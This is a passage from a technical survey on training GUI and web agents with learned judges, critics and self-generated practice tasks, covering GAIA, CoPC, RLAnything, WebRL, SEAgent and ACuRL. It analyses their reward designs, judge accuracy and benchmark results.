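Guessing would score 50% on a yes-or-no verdict, so GPT-4o's 33.5% suggests that it accepts most of the plausible-looking mistakes. It does slightly better as a reviewer, when it can read DS-RM's reasons. If every verdict is either right or wrong, each time GPT-4o overrules DS-RM it either corrects a mistake or introduces one. On hard cases, it corrected 1.3 more mistakes than it introduced per 100 verdicts, so if it overruled ten of those 100, it was right in fewer than six. On moderate cases, it introduced more mistakes than it corrected.

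The overruled cases are also the ones DS-RM learns from next, so many of its new labels may be wrong. GPT-4o may do better in live use, where the agent uses apps that DS-RM wasn't trained on. On hard cases from such apps, adding GPT-4o raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

### GAIA: a critic retrained on the choices it made

*GAIA* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a project at Xiaomi, trained a judge, called a critic, to check actions before the agent executes them. The critic is a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. It outputs "correct" or "wrong", and the probability of that word serves as its confidence.

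The labels come from two collections of human demonstrations, AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey. Wang and colleagues ran two versions of the agent UI-TARS on the recorded screens and compared each action with the human's. A click counted as correct if its distance from the recorded click was within 14% of the screen's size, and typed text had to match. This produced about 270,000 examples, half of them correct actions. UI-Genie used a similar comparison for part of its initial data, but GAIA also used it in the second round. In that round, the first critic chose among the agents' proposed actions, and Wang and colleagues compared its choices with the human's actions. They added about 82,000 of the results to the training data for a second critic.

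The agent is never retrained, so the critic also works with closed models such as GPT-4o. At run time, the agent proposes eight actions for each screen, and the critic picks the one it labels correct with the highest confidence. If the critic rejects all eight, the agent uses its first proposal. On the researchers' hardware, this takes 3.3 seconds per step, compared with 1.5 seconds for a single proposal.

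The table gives the percentage of steps on which the agent's action matched the human's. The AndroidControl columns use the version of the test in which the agent sees only the overall goal.

| Agent | AndroidControl: no critic | First critic | Second critic | GUI-Odyssey: no critic | First critic | Second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.2 | 17.0 | 18.8 | 11.4 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
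| Doubao | 62.4 | 64.4 | 66.0 | 43.8 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.6 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 40.2 | 43.7 | 44.8 |
| UI-TARS 1.0 | 58.2 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 55.8 | 64.5 | 65.6 | 32.9 | 47.8 | 50.2 |

The first critic accounts for most of the improvement, with average gains of 5.3 points on AndroidControl and 7.1 on GUI-Odyssey. The second adds a further 0.9 and 1.3 points. (The paper gives an average of 1.32 for AndroidControl, but its tables show that this is the GUI-Odyssey figure.) When the agents also received an instruction for each step, three of the five did slightly worse with the second critic than with the first.

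The critic's accuracy barely changed between rounds, rising from 83.19% to 83.56%. The second critic also had 30% more data, and Wang and colleagues did not train a comparison critic on the same number of extra examples gathered without a critic's guidance. The small gain may therefore come from the larger amount of data rather than from the loop.

A critic's accuracy also only loosely predicts how much it helps the agent. Wang and colleagues' second critic, which reasons before it answers, was right only 70.8% of the time. It still raised UI-TARS 1.5 from 32.9% to 44.1% on GUI-Odyssey, three quarters of the first critic's gain. They conclude that judging quickly works better than reasoning first, but the reasoning critic was trained on only 30,000 examples, about a ninth as many as the first critic.

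Recorded actions protect the critic from learning its own mistakes, but they also introduce a bias. In one of the paper's examples of the second critic outperforming the first, the agent could tap a Back icon or use the phone's system Back command, and either would have worked. The second critic picked the action the human had used, while the first picked the other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the first critic's choice was not inherently wrong. Some of the second critic's measured progress may therefore come from learning which of two good actions people happened to record.

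Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used the same source of labels in an earlier project, GuidNav, described in *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation*. They refined a reward model on actions proposed by GPT-4o, which they checked against recorded ones. They also tested it on 120 live phone tasks with human judges, which GAIA did not do. Choosing among GPT-4o's proposals with the reward model raised the success rate from 40.3% to 58.1%, so a judge trained on recorded actions can help an agent finish real tasks.

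### CoPC: proposing and ranking clicks

CoPC narrows the problem to a single click. In *Measure Twice, Click Once*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train one model to be both proposer and critic. The proposer reads an instruction such as "close the pop-up" and outputs five possible click positions. A program draws numbered markers at those positions on the screenshot. The critic looks at the marked screenshot and ranks the candidates, and the system clicks the top one.

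Existing datasets give the correct position for each instruction. Every candidate pᵢ gets a score that falls with its distance from the centre of the target, p*:

sᵢ = exp( −‖pᵢ − p*‖² / 2σ² )

The constant σ is half the target's width. A click on the centre scores 1, a click on the left or right edge scores 0.61, and a click one full width from the centre scores 0.14.

The proposer's accuracy reward is a weighted average of the five scores, plus a bonus for each candidate inside the target. Higher scores get more weight, so that one excellent guess can make up for several poor ones. The compensation is partial. With one perfect candidate and four worthless ones, the weighted average is 0.40, compared with 0.20 for a plain average and 1 for five perfect candidates. Left alone, this reward would still push all five guesses onto one spot. A coverage reward counteracts this by growing with the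 area over which the candidates spread:

R_cov = tanh( √(|det Σ| + ε) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the five positions, ε is a small constant, and tanh keeps the reward below 1.

The critic also has two rewards. R_top1 is the score s of the candidate it ranks first, and R_ndcg measures the quality of the whole ranking. R_ndcg adds up the candidates' scores, dividing the score at rank i by log₂(i + 1) so that the top places count most, and then divides this sum by the sum for the best possible ranking.

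The weights change during training. Wang and colleagues track a "maturity" for each role, a running average of the proposer's accuracy reward (C_P) and of the critic's ranking reward (C_J). Each role's extra reward is multiplied by the maturity of the other:

R_proposer = R_acc + C_J · R_cov

R_critic = R_top1 + C_P · R_ndcg

If the proposer spread its guesses before the critic could rank them, it would only produce more wrong clicks, so the rule is meant to hold back the pressure to spread until the critic is reliable. Better proposals also give the critic harder cases, because wrong candidates land on nearby buttons instead of empty background.

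However, C_J is an imperfect sign of reliability. With one perfect candidate and four worthless ones, a critic that ranked them at random would still average 0.59. If all five were equally good, any ranking would score 1. If the running average starts at zero, part of the weight's rise comes from the average still moving from zero toward the actual scores, since each update counts for only 1%.

CoPC does not reward the proposer and critic for agreeing with each other. The critic's two rewards and the proposer's accuracy reward depend on the known position, and the coverage reward depends only on how widely the candidates are spread. The proposer never receives the critic's opinion as a score, only a weight based on how well the critic has been ranking. This prevents the two roles from reinforcing each other's errors, which is a risk in UI-Genie, but it works only for tasks in which someone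 has already marked the answer.

The results need a careful choice of baseline. For Qwen3-VL-4B, averaging the paper's figures over eight test sets gives these rates of correct clicks:

| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, one direct click | 50.3 |
| Untrained model, proposing and ranking | 36.7 |
| Both roles trained with GRPO on accuracy rewards only | 51.9 |
| CoPC | 54.7 |

CoPC scores 18 points higher than the untrained model does in the same two roles, proposing clicks and choosing among them. The untrained model ranks candidates so poorly that it does far better by clicking once, and CoPC's gain over that direct click is 4.4 points. At least one of the untrained model's five candidates hits the target 50.8% of the time, 14 points more often than its critic picks a correct one. CoPC cuts that gap to about 4 points, so the critic's improvement accounts for more of the 18-point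 gain than better proposals do.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The full version scored 67.3%. It scored 63.2% without the coverage reward, 64.9% without the ranking reward, and 57.5% with fixed weights instead of shifting ones. Fixing the weights lowered the score more than removing either extra reward, which supports the idea that the rewards conflict when training begins. None of these experiments trains only the proposer or only the critic, which would be hard to do cleanly because the two roles share one network and training either changes both.

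### Training only one side

The most direct test for a GUI agent comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*. They trained an agent on OSWorld's desktop tasks, once with a fixed reward model and once with a reward model that learned alongside it. Both models started as Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. OSWorld's checking programs decide whether an attempt succeeded, which gives an outcome O of +1 or −1. For each step the reward model also gives three separate verdicts, S₁ to S₃, each +1 for a good step or −1 for a bad one. The agent's reward for the step is

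R = O + (S₁ + S₂ + S₃) / 3

and the reward model's reward for each verdict is R · Sⱼ.

Suppose two of the three verdicts call a step good. If the attempt succeeded, R is 1.33, so those two verdicts get +1.33 and the dissenting one gets −1.33. If the attempt failed, R is −0.67, so the two get −0.67 and the dissenting one gets +0.67. When the verdicts are split, the checking program's result therefore determines which side training reinforces. When all three agree, they get the same reward, so the reward model learns nothing from that step, even if all three are wrong.

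| Training | 230 tasks of the kinds used in training | 139 tasks of other kinds | Reward model's accuracy on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | 16.1 | 86.0 |
| Agent only | 48.3 | 19.8 | 86.0 |
| Agent and reward model | 49.6 | 20.0 | 88.7 |
| Agent, reward model and tasks | 52.1 | 21.3 | 91.3 |

Training the reward model along with the agent added 1.3 points on familiar kinds of task (three tasks out of 230) and less than one task out of 139 on unfamiliar kinds. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. Rewriting tasks that were too easy or too hard for the agent added more, though those gains are small too. About 70% of the total improvement came from training the agent alone, with a fixed reward model.

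A much better judge does not necessarily produce a much better agent. In the same paper's programming experiments, the judge writes tests for the agent's code. Joint training raised the share of correct tests on one benchmark from 27.8% to 73.3%, but the agent's own score rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%.

Studies of text-based agents found larger effects. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, trained a critic that reads an agent's attempt and writes advice for a second try. An external scorer rates both attempts, and the critic's reward depends on the improvement. With a model of 4 billion parameters playing each role, the scores were:

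| Test | No critic | Frozen critic | Critic trained alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| DeepSearch (answering questions by searching) | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

On two of the tests, the agent did worse with a frozen critic than with no critic. With a larger model, this happened only on SciWorld. Li and colleagues argue that the agent's typical errors change as it learns, so a frozen critic's advice stops being relevant. They grouped failures from early, middle and late training and found that the common causes changed. *OASES* (2026), a similar method for agents that search for information, also gave worse results without joint training, even when the frozen evaluator was a stronger model such as GPT-4o.

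One likely reason for the difference is the judge's role. In *No More Stale Feedback* the agent reads the critic's advice and acts on it, so poor advice immediately makes its actions worse. In RLAnything the program's check is part of every reward, which limits the harm a mediocre reward model can do. A GUI loop with no such check might depend more on keeping its judge up to date, but nobody has run this comparison on such a loop.

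The frozen judges in RLAnything, and apparently in *No More Stale Feedback*, were also untrained models. The experiments therefore compare a trained judge with an untrained one, and cannot separate the value of training a judge from the value of retraining it as the agent changes. Separating the two would require a third condition, in which the judge is trained to the same standard beforehand and then frozen. GAIA's second round comes closest to this comparison, and its advantage over the first critic was about one point.

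### What each source of labels can teach a judge

Outside labels can correct a judge even when it is confident and consistent, but they are available only where someone has recorded the action, marked the position or written the checking program. Such information can help far more than a second model's review. Li, Cao and colleagues gave DS-RM descriptions of the correct route through an app, for example that the user of a map app must swipe a panel to reach the charging-station search. DS-RM's accuracy on hard cases rose from 66.7% to 96.1%, whereas GPT-4o's review had added 1.3 points. The descriptions come close to giving away the answer, but the gain also shows that DS-RM mostly lacked knowledge of the apps.

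A second judge can supply knowledge that the first lacks, as GPT-4o did with the cinema date. But it helps only where it is right more often than the first judge, and a general-purpose model may not be more accurate than a judge that has specialised. Agreement between two judges is also weak evidence if both learned from similar data or miss the same things in a screenshot. The same limit applies to BlueLM-GUI's consensus of three judges.

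A judge can learn to be more consistent by training on its own verdicts. If each verdict is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time, so training on the majority verdict can make the judge more accurate. But on cases where each verdict is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, and the same training makes the judge worse.

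*RLAnything* directly measures this trade-off in a text-based household game. Wang, Xie and colleagues varied the weight of the reward model's own verdicts in its training, relative to the checked outcome. Raising that weight from 0.25 to 4 increased the reward model's agreement with a stronger model about which steps were good from 51.8% to 57.4%, but lowered its accuracy at predicting whether the attempt would succeed from 62.5% to 60.2%.

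## WebRL and SEAgent: new tasks made from what the agent can and cannot do

In *RLAnything*, rewriting tasks to match the agent's level helped slightly more than retraining the reward model. WebRL (2024) and SEAgent (2025) focus on creating suitable tasks. In both, a language model uses the record of the agent's earlier attempts to write new practice tasks, so that the agent may later solve tasks it could not solve before. Both keep the reward model fixed while the agent learns, so the reward model's judgments cannot gradually shift to favor the agent's habits. The agent can still learn behavior that the reward model mistakenly rewards. These mistakes can also affect the new tasks, because the judgments from one round influence which tasks are written for the next.

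### How WebRL turned failures into tasks

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained open language models on WebArena's copies of a forum, a code-management site, a map, an online shop and the shop's back office. The agents read a simplified version of each page's HTML, not screenshots. The paper used WebArena-Lite, a smaller edition with 165 test tasks and 1,186 training tasks, each with a demonstration and a checking program.

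The agent first learned from the demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning. It then attempted the training tasks, and the instructions it failed went into a failure set. Each of the next eight rounds began with GPT-4o writing new instructions for the same site, with failed ones as examples. GPT-4o was prompted to reuse the products, users and places in the examples, because a task about an invented product would be impossible.

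Two filters reduced the new instructions to 500 per round. One used the critic, a network that estimates the agent's chance of success, and kept only instructions with an estimate between 0.05 and 0.75. The other used GPT-4o with human-written rules to remove tasks that the sites don't support, such as asking the map for the weather. The agent attempted the remaining tasks, and a reward model judged the results. Instructions the agent failed to complete joined the failure set and could be used to generate tasks in later rounds.

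The main prompt is to generate new tasks of similar difficulty and greater variety, though Hu and colleagues describe this process as simplifying failed tasks. If the tasks become easier, it is mostly because the critic's filter keeps the variants that the agent has some chance of completing.

Qi and colleagues illustrate the process with a task from the shop's back office. In the first round, the agent failed to get the order quantity from a report on best-selling products. The instruction was confusing because it gave dates in October 2022 but ended with "for the year". The second round included a task to get the same figure for January 2022 "with a yearly interval", which makes it clear that the year is a setting in the report. The agent completed this version, so the wording of the first instruction was at least partly the obstacle. Qi and colleagues write that this success also helped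 the agent with the original task. They caution that the tasks they show for one round do not necessarily derive from those shown for the round before.

The critic's filter can accept impossible tasks, because the critic learns from the reward model's labels. Suppose the reward model wrongly passes 10% of attempts at an impossible task. An accurate critic would then predict a 10% success rate, which is inside the accepted range. The filter can't distinguish this task from one that is hard but possible, so the feasibility check has to remove it.

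### The KL-constrained objective

An agent that trains on new tasks every round may forget how to do the old ones. WebRL limits this partly through its objective, which includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The agent maximises the expected value of

Σₜ [ r(sₜ, aₜ, I) − β log( π(aₜ | sₜ, I) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ, I) ) ]

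Here I is the instruction, sₜ the agent's current situation and aₜ its action. The reward r is 1 at the end of an attempt that passes and 0 otherwise. The reference policy π_ref is the agent from the previous round, and β sets the cost of moving away from it. The best policy under this objective is

π*(a | s, I) = π_ref(a | s, I) · exp( A*(s, a, I) / β )

where A* is the action's advantage. With β = 1, an action with an advantage of 0.5 should become 1.65 times as likely as before, and one with an advantage of −0.5 should become 0.61 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the first factor would be 148, so a small β hardly restrains the agent at all.

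Training moves the agent towards this target by minimising the squared error

L = E[ ( β log( π_θ(a | s, I) / π_ref(a | s, I) ) − A(s, a, I) )² ]

The estimated advantage A combines the change in the critic's estimate after the action with the difference between the final result and the estimate before the action. Unlike simple imitation of successes, this loss can also make bad actions less likely. It works with attempts by any version of the agent, so Qi and colleagues could reuse old data. It also does not require trying several actions from the same page, which would be hard because it is difficult to return a website to an earlier state.

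The other protection against forgetting is a replay buffer, a store of earlier successes that the agent trains on again. WebRL replays at most twice as much old data as new data. It selects old actions by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, and keeps those whose tokens the current agent gives an average probability between 0.5 and 0.95. In a first-round test, this selection gave a success rate of 31.5%, compared with 29.1% for replaying everything and 23.0% for replaying only the least expected actions. The first two results differ by only four tasks out of 165, so the only clear finding is that replaying very unfamiliar data does harm.

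Adding failed attempts to the buffer made progress slower and less steady, because the agent also learned to avoid the correct actions in those attempts.

### A reward model trained once

WebRL needs a reward model because the newly written tasks have no checking programs. This 8-billion-parameter model takes the instruction, the list of actions and the HTML of the final page as input, and outputs "YES" or "NO". Qi and colleagues trained it on 12,200 examples labelled by checking programs. To get that many, they reworded the original training tasks, changed details such as product names and adjusted the checking programs to match.

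The reward model agreed with the checking programs on 80.8% of attempts at the test tasks and with human labels on 79.4% of 100 other attempts. Judges based on GPT-4 scored between 70% and 74%. Qi and colleagues do not report precision, the share of attempts judged successful that actually succeeded. The agent succeeded on roughly 20% of the test tasks when the loop began. At that rate, a reward model that misjudged a fifth of successes and a fifth of failures would have a precision of only 50%.

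WebRL's algorithm takes a finished reward model as an input and does not retrain it. Each round updates only the agent and the critic, and on new tasks the critic learns from the fixed reward model's judgements. Hu and colleagues write in their survey that WebRL trains its reward model on the current agent's attempts, which ties the model's updates to the agent's changing behaviour, but the WebRL paper does not support this. Their description may come from a passage in the paper which states that the reward model's training data included attempts by WebRL's own agents.

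A fixed reward model makes the same mistakes in all eight rounds. If it marks a failed attempt as a success, the attempt enters the replay buffer, and the agent may train on it again in later rounds.

### What WebRL's agent gained

The table gives the percentage of test tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed, according to WebArena-Lite's checking programs. DigiRL is an earlier reinforcement learning method that Qi and colleagues ran for eight rounds on WebRL's first set of new tasks.

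| Training | Forum | Code site | Back office | Map | Shop | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 4.8 |
| Demonstrations | 36.8 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| Demonstrations, then DigiRL | 57.9 | 26.7 | 37.1 | 33.3 | 17.8 | 30.3 |
| Demonstrations, then WebRL | 63.2 | 46.7 | 54.3 | 36.7 | 31.1 | 42.4 |

The paper's main result is a rise from 4.8% to 42.4%. Human demonstrations account for 15.8 points of that rise, and the loop accounts for the other 21.8. Half of the loop's gain came in the first round, which took the agent to 31.5%. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, rose from 23.0% after demonstrations to 49.1%.

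Progress was uneven across the sites. Success on the map tasks rose in the early rounds and then fell, and success on the code site fell slightly near the end. Qi and colleagues suspect that improvement on the shop and its back office lowered success on these two sites, so the KL penalty and replay buffer did not fully prevent forgetting. Overall success still trended upwards in four runs with different random seeds, and WebRL finished above every baseline.

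Qi and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without replay, the agent finished at about 25%, and without both replay and the KL penalty, it finished at 20.0%, slightly below where it started. It finished between 32% and 35% when they either removed only the KL penalty or used only the first round's tasks.

New tasks therefore seem to account for eight to ten points of the final score. But the agent with a fixed task set practised on 500 tasks, while the full version received 500 new ones in each of eight rounds, so the advantage could come from having more tasks, whether or not they matched the agent's abilities. Training an agent on equally many new tasks written without reference to its failures would help to separate these explanations, but the paper does not report such an experiment.

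Later projects used simpler training rules. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent directly on live attempts, with a reward for success or failure. In *WebGym* (2026), an agent that reads screenshots learns only from its successful attempts, which raised its success rate on the project's own test from 26.2% to 42.9%. Imitating successful attempts had reached only 23.0% in WebRL's comparison, but that baseline used a single round of attempts, so collecting new attempts may matter more than the exact update rule. *OpenWebRL* (2026) extends this kind of training to the live web, using GRPO after a small amount of supervised fine-tuning.

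### SEAgent: tasks from changes on the screen

WebRL could use more than a thousand example tasks and GPT-4o's knowledge of shops and forums. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent to learn unfamiliar software for which nobody had written tasks or recorded demonstrations. They tested their method on five desktop programs: the code editor VS Code, the image editor GIMP, the media player VLC, and LibreOffice's word processor Writer and presentation program Impress.

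SEAgent uses three models. The agent is UI-TARS with 7 billion parameters. The World State Model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, describes what each action changed on the screen and judges the attempt. The task generator is Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model whose only information about the program's current state comes from those descriptions.

The World State Model first describes the program's opening screen. From this description, the generator writes a short guidebook to the program and a set of basic tasks, about 150 per program on average. After the agent has attempted them, the generator revises both:

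(Uₚ₊₁, Iₚ₊₁) = M_task(Uₚ, Iₚ, Jₚ, Cₚ)

Here M_task is the generator, p the round, U the guidebook, I the set of tasks, J the verdicts on the attempts, and C the descriptions of changes.

In SEAgent's main example, the agent adds a rectangle to a slide in Impress. The World State Model's output describes a new panel with settings for fill, line, colour, width and transparency. The generator records these properties in the guidebook and uses them to write harder tasks, such as adding a red rectangle with 50% transparency.

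The SEAgent paper does not follow a failed task in the same detail, but its prompt and labelling rules show what would happen. If the agent added the red rectangle but typed 50 into the width box instead of the transparency box, the World State Model would judge the attempt a failure and identify the typing as the first error. The generator would be told that the task failed and that the rectangle's outline became thicker. Its prompt asks for tasks that break up previous errors and practise what the agent struggled with, so it might write one task to add a rectangle, followed by another to set its transparency to 50%. WebRL would give GPT-4o only the failed instruction, with no information about where the attempt went wrong.

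### Rewarding good steps and penalising errors

The World State Model reads the screenshots of the whole attempt before it labels individual actions. If the attempt succeeded without needless steps, the model labels every action as correct. If the attempt succeeded but needless steps began at step k, it labels only the actions before k as correct. In a failed attempt, it labels the actions before the first error as correct and the error as incorrect, and gives later actions no label. Needless taps in a successful attempt should therefore earn no reward, unlike in UI-Genie, which labels every step of a successful attempt as correct.

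SEAgent then uses the correct actions as an answer key. For each one, the agent proposes eight actions for the same screen, and a formula scores each proposal a against the recorded action a_T:

r = 1[a has the same type as a_T] + r_dist(a, a_T)

The first term is 1 if the two actions are of the same type, such as two clicks, and 0 if the types differ. The second ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on how close a click is to the recorded position, or how similar typed text is to the recorded text. GRPO then compares the eight scores. The agent learns to imitate its own approved actions one screen at a time, so an equally good alternative can receive a low score. Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) criticise this single-step training and SEAgent's assumption that software does not change in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*.

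A second loss is meant to make each incorrect action a_F less likely. Sun and colleagues give it as the average of

−log( π_θ(a | s, I) / π_ref(a_F | s, I) )

As printed, this loss does not directly penalise a_F. Training changes only the numerator, and minimising the loss raises the probability of action a. The intended penalty has a weight of 0.2 in the total loss. On VS Code, the agent scored 34.8% without the penalty, 37.7% with a weight of 0.2 and 23.1% with a weight of 0.8. The benchmark has only 23 VS Code tasks, which Sun and colleagues ran three times, so the gain at 0.2 is just two more successes in 69 attempts. The harm at 0.8 is much clearer.

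### SEAgent's fixed judge

Sun and colleagues trained the World State Model once, using attempts at 43 Chrome tasks from OSWorld. GPT-4o judged the attempts, and the researchers kept the 860 judgements that matched the results of OSWorld's checking programs. They added 1,000 pairs of screenshots with GPT-4o's descriptions of the differences. SEAgent needs no human labels for a new program, but training its judge, the World State Model, relied on checks that people wrote for Chrome tasks.

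On OSWorld attempts, the World State Model had a precision of 73.9%, close to GPT-4o's 74.6%. Without training on the descriptions of changes, its precision was 71.1%. On professional and office programs, precision was 69.3%, so about three in ten attempts that the model judged successful had failed.

The agent's improvement depends heavily on the quality of this judge. When Sun and colleagues replaced it with the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose precision on OSWorld was 26.8%, GRPO lowered the agent's score on VS Code from 13.0% to 11.6%. With the World State Model as the judge, GRPO raised the same initial score to 34.8%.

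The World State Model, the generator's parameters and the scoring formula stay fixed during the loop. Only the agent, the guidebook and the tasks change. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's reliability limits the whole system.

### From specialists to a generalist

Sun and colleagues first trained a separate specialist for each of the five programs. Each specialist then attempted the tasks generated during its training, which yielded 3,500 successful trajectories in total. The researchers fine-tuned a single new agent on these trajectories and trained it further with SEAgent on all five programs.

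The table gives success rates on OSWorld's own tasks. "Trained together" refers to an agent that learned all five programs from the start, and "merged" refers to the generalist made from the specialists.

| Program | Before | Specialists | Trained together | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | 13.0 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 40.5 |
| GIMP | 23.1 | 38.5 | 39.7 | 42.3 |
| Impress | 4.3 | 22.0 | 19.9 | 22.7 |
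| VLC | 11.8 | 33.3 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
| Writer | 4.4 | 29.0 | 26.1 | 31.8 |
| Average | 11.3 | 32.2 | 30.6 | 34.5 |

Fine-tuning on the specialists' trajectories produced an agent that scored 27.9%, and further reinforcement learning added 6.6 points. The merged agent's lead over the specialists is about three tasks out of 136, too few to show that it is better. Its lead over the agent trained on everything together is also small, and the merged agent had the benefit of five earlier training runs. Still, one agent is more convenient than five specialists, and it seems to have lost none of their skill.

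Sun and colleagues also trained specialists with WebRL's update method. They used the same task generator but had the World State Model judge only whole attempts. These specialists averaged 21.8%, compared with 32.2% for SEAgent's. The gap supports the use of step labels, although they had adapted WebRL to a different kind of agent and software.

### Self-made tasks and independent tests

SEAgent's progress looks very different when measured on its own tasks. The percentages below are the share of attempts that the World State Model judged successful. Round 0 uses the original agent, and each later round uses the agent after more training.

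| Program | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | 74 | 77 | 83 | 64 |
| GIMP | 67 | 77 | 79 | 65 |
| Impress | 70 | 76 | 75 | 63 |
| VLC | 75 | 74 | 77 | 66 |
| Writer | 66 | 73 | 74 | 70 |
| All attempts | 70 | 76 | 77 | 66 |

Before training, the agent passed 526 of 751 attempts (70%) at its own tasks but completed 11.3% of OSWorld's. After three rounds of training, it passed a slightly smaller share of its own tasks, while its OSWorld score nearly tripled. The self-made tasks were much easier than OSWorld's at first, and the judge's false positives probably widened the gap between the two pass rates.

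Success on self-made tasks cannot show whether the agent's abilities have widened. A good curriculum should keep the success rate steady, because the tasks get harder as the agent improves, but a generator that merely reworded tasks the agent could already do would also keep it steady.

In independent tests, both WebRL's and SEAgent's agents improved greatly on tasks that people had written and programs checked, using the same software the agents had practiced on. SEAgent's VS Code result may be slightly too high, because Sun and colleagues chose the weight of the penalty using the same test tasks. Neither paper tests whether this practice helps the agent with other programs or websites.

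SEAgent also helped with software new to the original agent. Sun and colleagues applied it to a later version of UI-TARS, which had probably already trained on data aimed at OSWorld. The agent gained three to five points on Impress, Writer and GIMP, and seven to eleven points on four scientific programs, including a rise from 0% to 10.6% on the mapping program GRASS GIS.

The source of the tasks seems to matter most in such unfamiliar programs. Sun and colleagues compared three ways to generate tasks, using the same judge and training method. NNetNav, an earlier system, lets the agent act first and then writes instructions to match its actions, so the tasks suit the agent almost by definition. The table gives success rates with two language models as the generator. Celestia is an astronomy program.

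| Task generation | VS Code, Qwen2.5-72B | VS Code, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Celestia, Qwen2.5-72B | Celestia, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL | 27.5 | 36.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| NNetNav | 34.6 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| SEAgent | 37.7 | 42.3 | 9.1 | 12.1 |

On VS Code, NNetNav's tasks worked about as well as SEAgent's, and a stronger generator helped every method. On Celestia, SEAgent's tasks worked better with both generators. Sun and colleagues found that NNetNav tended to produce many similar tasks and left much of a program unexplored, whereas SEAgent's guidebook helped its generator find new functions. SEAgent's lead on Celestia is only two or three tasks out of 33. Still, the results suggest that tasks within the agent's reach can be enough in a familiar program, but that the generator also needs new information from the software in an unfamiliar one.

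## ACuRL: continued learning when the software changes

SEAgent trained and tested its agents in the same version of each program. In ordinary use, programs receive updates, companies move to other operating systems and people change their screens. Xue and colleagues criticised SEAgent for assuming that software stays the same, and built ACuRL (February 2026) to keep an agent learning through such changes. The agent starts without demonstrations or human-written tasks. Between rounds, only the agent and the tasks change, while the judge stays fixed.

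The experiments cover six programs: LibreOffice's Impress, Writer and the spreadsheet program Calc, the email program Thunderbird, the mathematics program KAlgebra and the astronomy program Celestia. Xue and colleagues trained two agents, UI-TARS-1.5 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (8 billion).

### From an unfamiliar program to suitable tasks

The agent first explores the program. For the office programs, the researchers load documents collected from the web and prompt the agent to look through the tabs, panels and sections without changing anything. GPT-5 then uses the screenshots to write 256 tasks per round. "Zero human data" means that people supplied no tasks or demonstrations, though they did make the documents.

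The first set of tasks covers basic operations and serves only to measure the agent's level. The agent attempts each task eight times, and its success rate determines what GPT-5 writes next:

| Success rate on the old task | New task |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Practises one skill that the old task required |
| 30% to 70% | Similar difficulty, different situation |
| Above 70% | Harder, with an unrelated goal |

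In Impress, an early task was to rename a slide, and a later one was to draw a connector from the top of a pyramid to a piece of text. The researchers checked 144 tasks and found eight invalid, mostly because the wording was ambiguous or the program lacked the function the task required.

The agent trains with GRPO for three rounds of 75 updates. Each update uses eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, for a total of 28,800 attempts per program. Unlike SEAgent, ACuRL rewards whole attempts, so its agent can learn to recover from its mistakes.

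### The judge and its accuracy

The judge, CUAJudge, consists of prompted general-purpose models. Qwen3-VL picks out the important screenshots. GPT-5-mini then compares the first and last states and decides whether the attempt met every requirement of the task. An unrelated change to the document counts as a failure.

Human evaluators checked 288 attempts from the three training rounds and agreed with CUAJudge on 93.7% of them. Its overall precision was 94.5% and its recall 93.8%. Precision was 98.0%, 89.1% and 95.8% in successive rounds, so it did not decline steadily as the agent learned. But the evaluators worked from the same actions and screenshots as the judge, so they couldn't catch mistakes that never appear on the screen.

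CUAJudge did less well when measured against OSWorld's checking programs. It agreed with the programs on 87.5% of 1,444 attempts by four other agents. Its precision ranged from 82.1% on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 down to 42.1% on those by OpenAI's o3.

The low figure for o3 mostly reflects how rarely that agent succeeded. The published percentages imply a success rate of about 9%, compared with roughly half for ACuRL's agents on their own tasks. CUAJudge passed about 6% or 7% of the failures in both cases, and it also missed half of o3's few successes. A judge that rejected every attempt by o3 would have agreed with the checking programs 91% of the time, compared with 89.4% for CUAJudge. ACuRL's curriculum thus makes judging easier by keeping the agent's success rate near half.

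### Practice in one program

The table gives success rates before and after three rounds in each program. The test tasks come from existing benchmarks. CUAJudge did not score them, but GPT-5-mini graded some answers in KAlgebra and Celestia.

| Program (test tasks) | UI-TARS-1.5 before | After | Qwen3-VL before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impress (107) | 31.1 | 40.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |
| Calc (107) | 6.5 | 9.0 | 15.3 | 24.2 |
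| Writer (83) | 15.7 | 22.5 | 18.9 | 30.1 |
| Thunderbird (15) | 35.5 | 57.8 | 51.1 | 80.0 |
| KAlgebra (31) | 10.8 | 28.0 | 9.7 | 26.9 |
| Celestia (33) | 17.2 | 24.2 | 10.1 | 18.2 |

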